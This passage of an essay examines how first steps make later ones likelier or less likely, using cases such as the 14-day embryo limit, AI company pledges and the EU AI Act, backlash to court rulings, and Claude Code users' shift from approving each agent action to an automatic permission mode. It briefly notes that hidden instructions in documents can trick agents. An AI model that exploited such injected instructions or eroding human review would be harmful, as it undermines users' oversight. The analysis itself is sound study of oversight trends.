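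Supporters of a new limit have chosen it for different reasons. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) focuses on the first four or five weeks, when laboratory embryos are most useful to science because researchers can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos of that age. In November 2024 the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), backed a limit of 28 days, as the Health Council of the Netherlands had done a year earlier. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* that each project should have to justify the number of days it needed. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Under its plan, the regulator would also set an enforceable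 limit for each project.

This is the second kind of slope that Rizzo and Whitman describe. The law sets the limit at 14 days, so no laboratory has to argue that its 15-day-old embryo is much like a 14-day-old one. The dispute is over what the limit should be, and several numbers have a respectable case. In *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that promotes debate about fertility and genetics, a critic argued that if Parliament bans research while it is useless and permits it once it becomes useful, a later limit will be no more principled than the present one.

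The ethicist Anna Smajdor raised a similar doubt in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She suggested that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, because it forbade something scientists couldn't yet do, and they asked for an extension once they could. She added that the public hears about the benefits of longer research from the scientists who stand to gain from it. In the same collection, the biologist Norah Fogarty replied in effect that the decision belongs to society. She said the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists can't do it without studying the weeks when these problems begin.

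The British limit is still 14 days, and the HFEA acknowledges that only Parliament can change it. There is little sign that the limit has reduced scientists' demand for longer research, which grew as soon as such research looked possible. A Nuffield briefing of June 2026 reported that scientists were destroying embryos at 14 days because of the law, although they had the techniques to go further. The limit has therefore held back feasible research for some years, but far fewer than the 36 since 1990, because scientists previously lacked those techniques.

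Whether the 1990 Act made longer research less likely depends on the alternative. If Parliament had banned all embryo research (0), Britain would probably have no embryo laboratories asking for 30 days, so the Act probably made B more likely than a ban would have. If Parliament had allowed research with no limit, scientists could have gone past 14 days as soon as they knew how, so the 14-day line made B less likely than it would have been without one.

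The 14-day limit on embryo research also made the first step possible. Warnock thought that Parliament would never have permitted IVF and stem cell research on the word of scientists alone. Volokh makes a similar argument about gun rights, where the limit is a constitutional right rather than a criminal offence. The 14-day limit also gave researchers a reason not to press for more. In 2017, Warnock was persuaded that even two or three more days would teach scientists a surprising amount, but she asked them to wait. She feared that opponents would treat any extension as proof that they had been right about the slippery slope, and that researchers could lose what they had won if there were a new fight in Parliament.

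Meanwhile Parliament changed much of what surrounded the limit. As Thompson recounts, it has let clinics store embryos for longer, up to 55 years, and since 2015 it has let them alter embryos to avoid some inherited diseases. Since the limit was set, scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, these fall outside the British rules, so the 14-day limit does not restrict them.

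### Limits on AI and who can change them

AI companies have set limits on what they will build or sell, and the European Union has written some limits into law. Most of these limits are only a few years old, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to change.

| Limit | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons (2018) | Google's executives | Google removed it in February 2025 |
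| Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Anthropic's board | Anthropic withdrew it as a unilateral commitment in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses | Anthropic, though customers can go elsewhere | Anthropic kept it in February 2026, and the US government stopped buying |
| The prohibitions in the EU AI Act (2024) | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | Negotiators agreed to add a prohibition in May 2026 |

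In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge was meant to separate that work from work on weapons. The line was not perfectly clear, because it covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and many military tools have several purposes.

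Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google replaced a list that outsiders could check with a standard it interprets itself, and needed nobody's permission to do so.

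In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety policy promising to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it did not yet have the safeguards the policy required. For a time, keeping this promise took little sacrifice. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it added stronger safeguards and released the model, as the policy allowed. Pausing while competitors kept working would have been a much greater sacrifice.

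In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its commitment to pause even if others did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said governments had done less than it had hoped and tests for dangerous abilities were often inconclusive. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

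The pledge had some of the same weakness as the early 14-day rule, because Anthropic made it when the most demanding thresholds were still far off. But Anthropic could change its own policy, whereas the researchers who grew an embryo to 13 days in 2016 could not change the law themselves. A British scientist who obeys the 14-day rule also knows that every rival in Britain has to obey it, while a company that pauses on its own has no assurance that its rivals will follow.

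In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different limit. It had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they did not intend to do either of these things, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data into a picture of someone's life.

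Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the department's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the president's order and one supply-chain risk designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law, while it considered the case.

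The same executives dropped one limit and kept the other within days, so it is hard to explain whether a corporate limit lasts by who has the power to change it. The difference may be in what Anthropic stood to lose. A pause could have ended its place among the leading developers, whereas the refusal risked its business with one customer, though a powerful one. The excluded uses were also easier to describe to the public than the conditions for a pause, so people would have noticed a retreat. With only two cases, both explanations are no more than plausible.

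Anthropic kept its limit, but the department looked elsewhere. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department with AI for all lawful purposes, and said that the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Those terms may or may not prove as strict as Anthropic's, but a company's limit binds only that company, so a competitor can still meet the demand for a use it refuses.

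A law can bind every supplier at once. The EU AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, and companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The banned uses include scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly as a result, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and inferring emotions at work or school. EU legislators said their main reason was to protect fundamental rights.

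Many of these prohibitions have exceptions. A school or employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police generally may not use live face recognition in public places, but a member state can allow it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act doesn't cover AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have fallen outside it.

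By Rizzo and Whitman's reasoning, these exceptions give police less reason to attack the ban as a whole, but legislators could extend the list one crime at a time. The ban also applies only to live identification. Police may search recorded footage afterwards under looser conditions, so the distinction depends on how long they have to wait. The Act doesn't set a number of minutes, so nobody can check this limit by counting, as they can with Warnock's 14 days.

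So far legislators have expanded the Act's prohibitions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay and added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. They gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The original Act took about three years to pass, but this agreement took less than six months. Legislators could use the same procedure to loosen a prohibition just as quickly if enough governments and members of the Parliament supported it.

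## Backlash after a visible step

In 2005 the US Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take Susette Kelo's house to make way for private redevelopment. Cities had done this before, but many Americans first heard of it through Kelo's case, and they were furious. More than 40 states then changed their laws to restrict such takings, although some of the new laws did little. New London's victory therefore made it harder for other cities to do the same.

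For backlash to work like this, people who oppose B have to notice A, feel that they have lost something by it and know whom to blame. They then have to organize and resist B more strongly than they would have otherwise. Any of these steps can fail. A technical change may go unnoticed, or angry people may have no group to join. A group that campaigns loudly against B may have planned to do so whether or not A passed, in which case its campaign isn't backlash. Schraub thinks A is especially likely to increase resistance if it caught its opponents off guard.

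Depoorter's *The Upside of Losing* argues that a major court victory may also give supporters a false sense of security while it inspires the other side. Losing can help a cause because the losing party becomes a vivid example of what is wrong with the law. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a factory supervisor paid less than her male colleagues, had complained too late, and Congress changed the deadline rule in January 2009. Refusing A can therefore provoke a reaction too, so anyone who opposes B has to judge which side the decision on A will rouse more.

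### When a first step loses its own supporters

B can also become less likely when A works badly and loses supporters. Canada passed a law in 1995 requiring owners to register rifles and shotguns. The government expected fees to cover all but about C$2 million of the cost. In 2002 the auditor general reported that the programme would cost about C$1 billion by 2005. Many rural gun owners had opposed the registry from the start, but the overspending gave people who owned no guns a reason to turn against it. Parliament abolished the registry in 2012, and the government destroyed most of the records.

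The failure ruled out stricter controls only for a time. In 2020, after a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people, the government banned about 1,500 models of firearm. The end of the registry made this ban harder to enforce, because officials no longer had a record of who owned many of the banned rifles.

A taxpayer who supported the registry but disliked its cost might accept a cheaper one, while a gun owner who thinks the state has no business listing guns will object however well it runs. Accidents can drive supporters away much faster than costs do, as happened to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

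### Why partial success provokes the most opposition

In 1996 the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg identified three conditions that make a movement likely to provoke a countermovement, meaning an organized campaign against its goals: the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group has political allies. They argued that countermovements are most likely when the movement has had moderate success, because few people feel threatened by a movement that has achieved almost nothing, and opponents see little point in fighting one that has won decisively.

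An invented example shows why the risk of backlash is greatest when campaigners are about halfway to their goal. Gun owners would lose 100 units from a complete victory for gun control, and organizing would use up 15. When campaigners have won a tenth of what they want, gun owners have lost 10 units and have a 90% chance of recovering them if they organize, so the expected gain from organizing is 9 units. When campaigners have won nine-tenths, gun owners have lost 90 units but have only a 10% chance of recovering them, so the expected gain is again 9. At the halfway point, they have lost 50 units and have a 50% chance of recovering them. The expected gain is then 25 units, and this is the only one of the three cases where it exceeds the 15 units used up by organizing.

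A modest first step is often a partial success of this kind. It may suit someone who wants A and fears B, because it mobilises B's opponents while they still have something to defend. A movement that wants both has some reason to wait until it can win A decisively. Meyer and Staggenborg also noted that countermovements survive more easily in countries with many centres of power, such as the United States, because a group that loses in court can try Congress or a state legislature.

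One movement may be easier to rouse than its opponent. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. The two movements did not roughly mirror each other, although earlier theory had assumed that opposing movements would.

### Brown v. Board of Education

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. Some border states complied fairly quickly. In Kentucky more than half of Black pupils attended school with white pupils by 1963–64. But in South Carolina, Alabama and Mississippi, not one Black child attended an integrated public grade school in 1962–63. Little changed in the South as a whole until Congress acted, according to figures the legal historian Michael Klarman cites in *How Brown Changed Race Relations* (1994).

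| School year | Black children in the South who attended school with white children |
|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Klarman argues that *Brown* helped to end segregation mainly through the resistance it provoked. The ruling united white southern opposition to racial change, which had been scattered. Moderate politicians lost ground to men who competed to sound the most extreme. Between 15% and 25% of white southerners told pollsters they would support violence if necessary to keep schools segregated. In Birmingham, Alabama, police commissioner Bull Connor promised the Ku Klux Klan 15 minutes to attack the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses, in return for its political support. He won re-election, as Klarman recounts in an essay for Oxford University Press's blog.

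The violence that kept such men in office eventually led to their defeat. In 1963 television showed Connor's officers using dogs and fire hoses on peaceful demonstrators, many of them children. Two years later viewers saw state troopers beat marchers at Selma. White northerners who had been indifferent began to demand action, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The Civil Rights Act allowed the government to cut off federal money to segregated schools. By 1967–68 federal money made up between 17% and 20% of school budgets in the three most resistant states.

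If *Brown* is A and integrated southern schools are B, A would have seemed in 1960 to have made B harder, but by 1973 it might have seemed to have made B easier. The case also fits Meyer and Staggenborg's account, because *Brown* was a complete victory in law but a small one in practice, so white southerners felt threatened and still had good reason to think they could win.

Klarman acknowledges that other historians had already documented the separate links in this chain, which he put together. The weakest link is the claim that the violence depended on *Brown*. Southern resistance had flared up in 1948, when President Truman proposed civil rights laws, and police might have attacked demonstrators even without the ruling. Many demonstrators also said that *Brown* had inspired them, which would make its contribution more direct. Klarman doubts that this inspiration mattered as much as scholars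 assume. In a 1955 survey, only 17% of white northerners had discussed the ruling in the previous week, compared with 60% of white southerners. The Montgomery bus boycott did far more than *Brown* to draw national attention to civil rights, and it had little to do with the ruling.

The final turn also required a powerful audience that had not yet taken a side. Black southerners, most of whom could not vote, had suffered this violence for decades before white northerners saw it on television. Where no such audience exists, or nobody shows it what is happening, the backlash may succeed.

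### Abortion before and after Roe v. Wade

Many Americans think the Supreme Court provoked a similar reaction in 1973, when *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion. On this view, states were gradually reaching compromises until the Court took the decision away from them. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011) argue in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* that the conflict was well under way before the ruling.

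Between 1967 and 1970, 12 states allowed abortion in limited circumstances, such as rape or danger to the woman's health, and another four allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. The Catholic Church fought these laws state by state. In April 1967 its American bishops noted that reform campaigns had spread from 12 states to 31 in about seven months, and voted $50,000 for a national effort to stop them. That effort produced the National Right to Life Committee, nearly six years before *Roe*.

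The legislative reforms then stopped. Bills failed in 12 states in 1971 and 1972, although 64% of Americans in a Gallup poll in the summer of 1972 thought the decision to have an abortion should belong to a woman and her doctor. New York's legislature voted to restore its old ban, but the governor vetoed the bill. In Michigan, opponents of a reform measure spent $250,000 on radio and television advertising.

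Political parties widened the conflict for their own reasons. In the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to leave the decision to the woman and her doctor. But President Nixon's strategists saw that attacking abortion could draw Catholics away from the Democrats, and by the 1972 campaign his supporters were linking his opponent, George McGovern, with "amnesty, abortion and acid". Ordinary voters took much longer to divide along party lines, and Republicans did not oppose abortion in greater numbers than Democrats until the late 1980s.

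This history undermines the idea that courts are uniquely provocative, but it supports a broader account of backlash. The first step, the laws of 1967 to 1970, alarmed a well-organized minority, which blocked further legalization by state legislatures even though most of the public favoured it. But reform may have stalled partly because the most willing states had already acted. As Greenhouse and Siegel say, the conflict before *Roe* can't show what caused the conflict after it.

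In *Can Policies Affect Preferences?*, Chen, Levonyan and Yeh measured the effect of later rulings on opinion, using federal abortion cases from 1971 to 2004. Courts assign judges partly by chance, so some places got a more liberal ruling through luck, not because their residents were more liberal. Rulings in favour of abortion rights turned opinion against legal abortion, especially among Republicans, but only briefly.

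### Did gay-rights victories turn the public against gay rights?

In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Within three years roughly twenty states had amended their constitutions to define marriage as between a man and a woman. Klarman considers this another backlash and adds that the ruling may have helped President Bush win Ohio, and with it the 2004 election.

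The political scientist Thomas Keck argued in 2009 that critics of gay-rights litigation had overlooked its gains. He looked at antidiscrimination laws, parenting and the recognition of couples as well as marriage, and found that policy had continued to move in favour of gay rights during the years of supposed backlash. Between 2005 and 2007, legislatures in Connecticut, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington created civil unions or domestic partnerships. Opponents had also mobilised without a court ruling to provoke them. In 1977 voters in Dade County, Florida, repealed an antidiscrimination ordinance that their elected commissioners had passed a few months earlier.

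Most states that amended their constitutions in the backlash already banned same-sex marriage by statute, so the amendments took little from couples at the time, but they made the bans harder to repeal. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 42% in 2004 to 60% in 2015, according to Gallup, but the amendments remained, and a legislature could no longer lift a ban just by passing a law. In most of these states, couples had to wait for federal judges to strike down the bans, the last of which fell with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015.

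Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for backlash among the public. They defined it as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion about a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo. For *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), they recruited 2,402 people online and gave each person one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another the legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth was about gun control. People who read about gay rights were no more hostile to gay people or same-sex marriage than those who read about gun control. The researchers also found no backlash among evangelical Christians or people who strongly believed in social hierarchy.

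Bishin and colleagues also studied a real event, because a short story about Oregon might be too mild to anger anyone. On one day in June 2013, the Supreme Court issued two rulings in favour of same-sex couples, one of which cleared the way for marriages in California. The researchers surveyed a new group of people over the following days and found no change in opinion or in how strongly people felt. The participants were online volunteers, who are not typical of the country, and a few days is too short to detect a slow reaction, though the researchers say that national survey data gave them no reason to think they had missed one.

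Fontana and Braman (2012), in *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash?*, tested whether people react more strongly to courts than to legislatures. Just before the 2010 congressional elections, they assigned 2,000 American adults to read that either the Supreme Court or Congress had protected a right to same-sex marriage or a right to carry a concealed gun, or to read nothing. The stories were false, but most readers believed them. Average support for each right was about the same whichever institution they had read about.

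The average hid a growing gap between people who valued equality and community and people who valued hierarchy and individual responsibility. The two groups moved in opposite directions, and further apart after a decision by the Court than after one by Congress. The stories also changed how likely people said they were to vote, but not as a theory of backlash would predict. Where the effect was clear, people who valued hierarchy and individual responsibility became keener to vote, even after a win for their side on guns, and the other group became less keen. Fontana and Braman had no explanation for this that they were willing to defend.

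These experiments can't detect what an organized minority does after a defeat. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and his colleagues argue that opposition to gay rights came from political and religious leaders, not from a shift in public opinion. Their book *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) traces this pattern up to November 2015, when Houston voters repealed an anti-discrimination ordinance after a campaign that focused on who could use women's toilets. National support for same-sex marriage was then at a record high. A movement that looks only at opinion polls after A may therefore underestimate the opposition to B.

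American support for the death penalty rose after the Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia* in 1972. Polls from 1969 to 1971 showed about 50% in favour and 40% against. According to Klarman, this 10-point gap grew to 25 points within a few months of the ruling and to 35 within another year. Rising crime probably explains part of the increase, since support had been growing since 1966. But the speed of the change suggests that people who had taken the death penalty for granted began to defend it when they thought they might lose it for good. By 1976 some 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and the Court allowed executions to resume.

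### Local losers in Ontario

A widely popular policy can still provoke a damaging reaction among the few people it burdens. In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed a law that offered companies long contracts for renewable energy and took away local councils' power to block wind farms. Dalton McGuinty, then premier, later said that local control would have killed the policy. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but more than 50 local groups campaigned against it and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions opposing turbines.

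Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how many votes the Liberals lost because of this in the 2011 election. She studied 6,186 voting precincts in the 26 districts where companies had proposed wind farms. Turbines were proposed in 184 precincts and already running in 52. Companies chose windy sites and communities could not refuse the turbines, so local politics did not determine where they went. Stokes compared how each precinct's vote changed over three elections, and checked the result by using wind speed to predict where the turbines would go.

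The Liberals lost between 4 and 10 percentage points in precincts with a proposed or working turbine, and the effect reached about 3 kilometres. Most of the loss came from people who switched parties, not from new voters. Voters in the same precincts barely punished the national Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, so they seem to have known which level of government was responsible.

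Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes in total. That is a tiny share of the electorate, but the party fell one seat short of a majority, and journalists blamed the turbines. The government then stopped approving new wind projects for a time. A few thousand angry people in the right places had more influence on the next step than the 90% who told a pollster they liked wind power but voted on other issues.

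Politicians who support wind farms do not always lose votes over them. In the United States, Democratic candidates have tended to gain about 1.7 percentage points of support for every 100 megawatts of wind power where wind farms were built. Whether neighbours oppose a wind farm may depend on whether they share in the income and had a say in the decision.

### Microsoft withdraws Recall and brings it back

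In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it on a new range of laptops on 18 June, switched on by default. Security researchers who tried an early version found that it stored text from the screenshots in a database that malicious software could easily read. The British data protection regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

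On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and that users would have to prove their identity to search it. A week later it withdrew the feature from the launch. In September it described a redesigned version that encrypted the pictures and could be removed from users' computers. Testers received it in November, and Microsoft released it to owners of the new laptops in April 2025.

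The opposition delayed Recall by about ten months and changed its terms, but did not stop it. Most of the early criticism was about security, and Microsoft could address that by fixing an insecure database. People who did not want software recording their screens got a switch, but other people's computers could still record the messages they sent. Resistance then continued elsewhere, as when a movement loses in court and turns to Congress. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking Windows from taking pictures of its chats.

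Microsoft's next step was to let AI agents work with files on a user's computer. In November 2025 the head of Windows wrote that the system was "evolving into an agentic OS", and so many users replied angrily that he publicly acknowledged their complaints. By then Microsoft was already testing the agent features with the main setting off by default. It may have learned to do this from Recall, but it had a separate reason for caution, since hidden instructions in a document or web page can trick an agent into doing harm.

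### Opposition to AI and data centres

The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Worry then levelled off while many more people began using AI, so the polls fit a reaction to AI's sudden arrival better than one that grows with each new product. General worry also gives people no obvious target, whereas a data centre, the warehouse of computers on which AI runs, is in a specific place and usually needs a permit.

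Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Delays made up roughly three-quarters of each total. The news service Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Neither count shows how many projects would have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity.

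In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the first step came before the resistance. For years developers could build in some areas without the county board's approval. In March 2025, after residents complained about noise, power lines and buildings close to their homes, the board ended this automatic right. Developers can still apply, but each new project now needs a public hearing and a vote.

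Data centres also have less public support than Ontario's wind turbines had. In a Gallup poll of March 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. The costs of data centres can also fall on people who live far from them. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, angry about rising electricity bills, removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's main power company. Data centres were a prominent issue in the campaign, though bills had risen for other reasons too, including the cost of a nuclear plant.

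Companies have responded by changing what they offer. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use, to replace more water than they consume and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. These promises address complaints about bills and water, but do nothing for people who object to the noise or to AI itself.

Opponents have found it harder to win statewide. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Nationally, construction has sped up. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, up from about $400 billion in 2025.

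A project that one community rejects can also go ahead nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have needed city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that uses far less water. In December state regulators approved the project's electricity supply. Stokes had warned of a harsher outcome in Ontario, where wind farms that one town blocks would end up in a poorer town less able to organize.

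## Agent permissions: what users did after starting with narrow ones

A person who uses an AI agent can widen its permissions in seconds, without winning a vote or a court case. If narrow permissions satisfied people, most would keep them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful test because Anthropic has published figures on what its users did. The agent writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission before changing any file or running any command.

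Users could turn these questions off for themselves, and Anthropic could change the default setting for new sessions. By November 2026, both had happened on a large scale.

### From asking every time to an automatic default

Before March 2026, users who were tired of permission prompts could give standing approval to a particular kind of command, or switch off all permission checks with an option whose name began with "dangerously". On 24 March Anthropic previewed an automatic mode, in which software approves or refuses most actions for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a "middle path" between constant prompts and no checks.

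Whether the automatic mode counts as A or B depends on where a user starts. It was a large step for users who had been approving every action, because the agent could now do most things without asking. But it was a more modest alternative (A) for users who were about to switch off all checks (B), and it might keep them from doing so.

Anthropic widened access in stages. According to All Things How, subscribers to the Max plan could use the mode without a special start-up option from 16 April. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that the company added the cheaper Pro plan. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could opt in from early June (Anthropic, 2026), and the mode became generally available on 10 July.

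Anthropic then announced on 7 August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in automatic mode from 14 August. Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed on the 14th that the change had begun. People who had already chosen another default might get one invitation to switch. By 28 September, Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described automatic mode as the default since a recent version of the software. That version starts in automatic mode in both the terminal and VS Code, a popular code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

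On 22 October Anthropic said that the mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans, which would extend it well beyond programmers. By then the agent was available to more people and could do more, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Cowork, which does office work with a user's files, went from a preview in January to general release in April, and on 16 September Anthropic began offering its abilities in every conversation. Since March, subscribers had also been able to let Claude operate their computers by pointing and clicking. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, still lists a setting that makes Claude wait for approval "before anything significant".

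Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that don't stop to ask, because it sells access to its models and an agent that doesn't wait for answers can do more work. It reported that Team and Enterprise customers who used the automatic mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although the busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt it. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the mode needs, which removed one reason for them to keep answering the agent's questions. Nearly all the figures on Claude Code's users also come from Anthropic, which published many of them to justify the new default.

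### What users did while the default was still to ask

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action, but they may still have been paying attention. Most requests probably concern routine commands, and someone who sees 50 in a day and refuses 3% of them still refuses one or two. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, so they were willing to say no when a question seemed worth their time. The two rates measure different things, though, because users often reject a plan just to ask for a different design.

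By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing approval that let the agent run some or all shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who had approved every such command. Another 43% had approved anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a standing approval wrote one with almost no limits, although the setting also allowed narrower ones.

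The share of users with a standing approval was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Part of that rise may be accumulation, because an approval that someone wrote for one project in January still counts in June. Claude Code had also begun to encourage standing approvals. In April it gained a command that searches a user's past sessions and proposes actions to approve in advance, according to All Things How. The command proposes only safe, read-only actions, so it does not explain the much broader approvals.

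In the same figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off all checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks switched off.

Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (the time from an instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

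Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the difference less weight, reporting that these users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate also leaves out the requests that newer users refuse, so it can't show which group stops the agent more often overall.

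The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. But the median stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable too, which suggests that most use did not expand.

However, the median can stay stable while users' behavior changes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers tend to give the agent less freedom, so they may have lowered the median while existing users raised it. Better models can also finish the same job sooner, which shortens turns even if users give the agent more freedom. Turn length is also only loosely related to permissions, because an agent can run several commands in 45 seconds with or without approval.

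### Trust, fatigue or a different group of people

Experienced users might let Claude Code run without approval more often because cautious users had left. Suppose 100 people try it. From the first day, 20 let it run without approval and the other 80 approve every action. If 50 of the 80 get fed up with the questions and leave, 20 of the remaining 50 run it without approval. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, about the rise Anthropic found, although nobody has changed their habits.

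Anthropic's figures can't rule this out, because they group sessions by the user's experience at the time and don't report how the same people changed. They also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing these users' later sessions with their first 50.

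Better models are another possible cause. Anthropic argues that if they were the whole explanation, the longest turns would have jumped with each new release, whereas they grew smoothly. But users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce smooth growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product and the staff's skill probably improved over the same months, so these changes can't be attributed to the models alone.

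Better models also lead people to attempt larger jobs, where approving each step is impractical. On Anthropic's developer platform, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions on complex ones. Someone willing to approve five steps may not be willing to approve 500, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

Trust and fatigue are hard to tell apart, because both lead people to click "allow". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Trust was part of the reason, since 57% were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. But interviewees also said that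 requests came too fast to read and that deadlines left no time to review them. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

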